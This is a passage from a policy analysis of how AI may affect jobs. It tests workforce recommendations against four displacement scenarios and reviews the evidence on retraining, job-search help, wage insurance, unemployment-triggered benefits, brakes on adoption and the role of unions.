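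The recommendation on science and computing courses is the hardest to reconcile with The Conference Board's own research, because its index that same year rated those fields about twice as exposed to AI as manual trades and production. General mathematics and science are a safer choice than training for a particular technical job. Statistics, for example, is still useful in many occupations. Nobody knows which technical jobs employers will be filling in 2032, when a student who started high school in 2024 would finish a four-year degree.

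The key recommendations include training and job search help for displaced workers, but no income support while they look for work. They also don't address how companies and workers should share the gains from AI. Publicly funded training helps workers and also gives employers more skilled applicants. Income support mainly helps workers, and employers might have to pay higher taxes for it. The Conference Board's announcement of the September 2026 webcast had a similar emphasis, describing a "dual mandate" for leaders to speed up productivity and innovation while improving workers' skills and keeping their trust.

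### Measures that pay off in every scenario

A no-regret measure is one whose benefits are at least as large as its costs in every scenario. If a measure costs *C* and brings a benefit *B* that depends on the scenario, the condition is

*B* ≥ *C* in all four scenarios.

The no-regret test is stricter than requiring a measure to pay off on average. If a law firm's training pays off only under uneven disruption, it may still be a good bet, but it is not a no-regret measure because the firm will regret the expense in the other scenarios. The advantage of the stricter test is that leaders don't have to estimate how likely each scenario is.

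The table gives a rough judgment of how each 2024 recommendation would do. It assumes that concentrated gains come without large job losses.

| Recommendation | Gradual augmentation | Concentrated gains | Uneven disruption | Massive displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers review work and retrain staff | Helps | Helps mostly at firms already ahead | Helps staff who can change roles | Helps few |
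| Apprenticeships | Helps | Helps people enter leading industries | Helps if the occupation is growing | Too few places |
| Science and computing courses | Helps | Helps if technical staff share the gains | May lead to shrinking jobs | May lead to vanished jobs |
| Stackable credentials | Helps a little | Helps a little | Helps a lot | Helps few |
| Training and job search help for displaced workers | Costs little, as few need it | Costs little, as few need it | Helps a lot | Too few openings |
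| Research and regional investment | Uncertain | Helps places that are behind | Probably too slow | Too slow |
| Government expertise | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

The case for building government expertise in AI is clearest, because it costs little and officials need to understand AI whatever happens to jobs. Collecting better data on AI and employment is justified for the same reasons. A basic review of workflows is probably justified too, since a company that knows which tasks its staff do can use the information to expand, retrain staff or cut jobs.

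Stackable credentials come close to passing, because people change occupations for many reasons unrelated to AI. They would be more useful if states also checked which licenses and certificates are necessary. Ramírez and colleagues point out that credentials can block moves workers could otherwise make. A hospital has good reason to require a license for nurses but perhaps not a degree for schedulers.

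Only small measures work in all four scenarios. The expensive ones, such as large training programs or regional investment, fail in at least one. They may still be worth funding, but anyone who proposes them has to argue that the scenario they suit is likely enough to justify the expense.

### What retraining achieves

Retraining is central to the 2024 brief, and economists have studied it for decades. The closest precedent for helping workers displaced by AI is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program Congress created in 1962 for people who lost jobs to imports. Workers applied to the Labor Department, and if an investigator found that trade had caused their layoffs, they could get free training and income support while they trained. The department's authority to accept new groups of workers lapsed in July 2022.

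Some investigators approved more applications than others, and applicants were assigned to them almost at random. The economist Benjamin Hyman used this in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) to estimate the program's effect. Over ten years, it raised workers' total earnings by about $50,000, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. By the tenth year, they no longer earned more than similar workers whose applications had failed. For someone who loses $15,000 a year after a layoff, $50,000 would replace a third of the ten-year loss.

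An official evaluation, *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012), was much less favorable. D'Amico and Schochet found that participants still earned less after four years than similar laid-off workers outside the program, and estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. Hyman's result is more convincing because the comparison relies on chance, whereas the official evaluators had to match participants with unemployed people who looked similar in the data but may have had better prospects. Four years is also a short time to judge training that can take two years.

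The gains from retraining depend heavily on what people study. *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. It found that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised them by 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while less technical courses brought little or nothing.

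Even after the average gain, most of the loss remains. If a $60,000 salary falls to $45,000, a 9 percent gain restores about $4,000 of the lost $15,000, and a 13 percent gain restores about $6,000. These workers also studied long before generative AI, which can now do part of the technical work that paid best.

Training programs get the best results when they prepare people for specific jobs that local employers are trying to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs, which raised earnings by about 12 to 34 percent. But the programs served low-wage workers and screened applicants, so an office manager in their fifties might gain less.

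Simple help with finding a job can work as well as a training course. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) reports a large randomized trial of federal job centers in which one-on-one help from staff raised earnings. Offering money for training as well brought no further gain within 30 months. Job-search help is cheap and governments can expand it quickly, so it is one of the better candidates for a no-regret measure.

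All of this evidence comes from economies in which other employers were hiring. It supports retraining under uneven disruption, especially for occupations with vacancies, but gives little reason to expect it to work under massive displacement. A newly qualified bookkeeper would then be competing with millions of others for jobs that AI was also learning to do.

The trade program also shows why it could be a mistake to reserve help for people displaced by AI. Officials would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff, and employers' explanations are unreliable. A translator whose agency lost its clients to a chatbot might not qualify, while a worker at a company that used AI as an excuse for cuts might. Helping all displaced workers avoids this problem. It would also help people right away, because employers lay off millions of people even when the economy is healthy.

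Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* makes the related case that uncertainty about the pace and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. Equitable Growth is a think tank that studies inequality, so it has its own reasons to favor a stronger safety net. But the argument for helping all displaced workers holds even if AI displaces few people.

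### Support that grows with unemployment

A government can prepare for the worst scenario without paying in advance, by passing a law that automatically raises support when unemployment is high. The United States already extends unemployment benefits this way on a small scale.

Suppose a new law paid $25,000 a year for each unemployed person above 6 percent of the labor force. In a labor force of 170 million, it would cost the following in each scenario in the model by Korinek and colleagues:

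| Scenario | Unemployment rate | People above the 6 percent line | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Substantial | 4.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme | 11.9% | 10 million | $250 billion |

In the extreme scenario, $250 billion is less than 0.6 percent of GDP, and GDP is more than $10 trillion higher than it would be without AI. Paying for the support would be easier than agreeing on it during a crisis, which is a good reason to pass the law early. The law would also pay out in an ordinary recession, when unemployed people need help just as much.

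But a law tied to the unemployment rate would miss some of the harm. It would do nothing for graduates who never get a first job if unemployment stays low, or for accountants who keep working for much lower pay. Wage insurance could help some people whose pay has fallen. The trade program offered it to workers over 50 who took a new job that paid less than $50,000 a year. It replaced half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 would have received the full $10,000.

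Hyman, Kovak and Leive found in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) that people eligible for wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. They estimated that the program paid for itself, because people who work pay taxes and don't claim unemployment benefits. Wage insurance costs little when few people lose their jobs, but like retraining, it helps only those who can find another job.

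### Slowing AI down or steering it

The 2024 brief focuses mostly on helping workers adapt to AI. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts possible policies into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and its title suggests that governments should not rely on one kind alone. In the ordinary sense of these words, the 2024 brief contains a steer (support for research on technology that complements people), a modest buffer (help for displaced workers), and no brakes.

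A brake could be a rule that companies must give a year's notice before they replace a department with AI. (The example is not from Brookings.) This would not save the jobs, but it would spread out the layoffs. If 15 million people lost their jobs over four years instead of two, and each needed a year to find work, unemployment would rise by about 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.4. The rule would also delay useful software, which under gradual augmentation would hurt customers and workers for no good reason. A brake is therefore not a no-regret policy, and the case for one depends on how likely sudden displacement is.

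Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues more cautiously that AI's effects will be uneven and call for targeted, adaptive policy instead of sweeping intervention. This fits the evidence in late 2026, when the clearest signs of harm are among young workers in a limited set of occupations. But targeting is difficult because exposure scores are a poor guide to who uses AI, let alone who loses a job. A program for the most exposed occupations could spend heavily on engineers who are doing well and miss clerks who are struggling. The advice to adapt, by moving money as the data change, is more useful than the advice to target.

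*Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the December 2026 final report of the task force that SCSP runs with the chipmaker NVIDIA, proposes policies to expand opportunity, support workers through potential disruption and strengthen American competitiveness. NVIDIA makes money when companies use more AI, so it has a clear interest in policies that help people adjust to AI and little interest in policies that slow AI adoption. Competitiveness is a fair concern, since a country that slows its own companies may lose business to others, but a policy could make the country as a whole more competitive and still leave displaced workers worse off.

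The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by labor unions, diagnoses the problem differently. Its economists Bivens and Zipperer argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) that technology by itself does not hold down pay. They think wages have lagged behind productivity for decades because policymakers weakened unions and labor standards and tolerated high unemployment. They therefore want governments to keep unemployment low, make it easier to join a union, and strengthen labor standards and social insurance, whatever effects AI has.

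This argument is strong in the gradual augmentation and concentrated gains scenarios, where most people keep their jobs and the question is who gets the extra income. Bargaining can also affect how employers use AI. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules that stop studios from treating AI-written text as source material, a practice that could have reduced writers' credit and pay. Few workers can do the same, because only about 6 percent of private-sector employees belong to a union.

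Bargaining power protects workers less when AI can do the whole job. An employer who can replace a clerk with much cheaper software doesn't need the clerk's agreement, and a higher wage gives the employer more reason to switch. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, unemployment is much higher if wages fall slowly than if they fall immediately. A union that kept pay from falling would protect the members who stayed employed, but more workers would lose their jobs.
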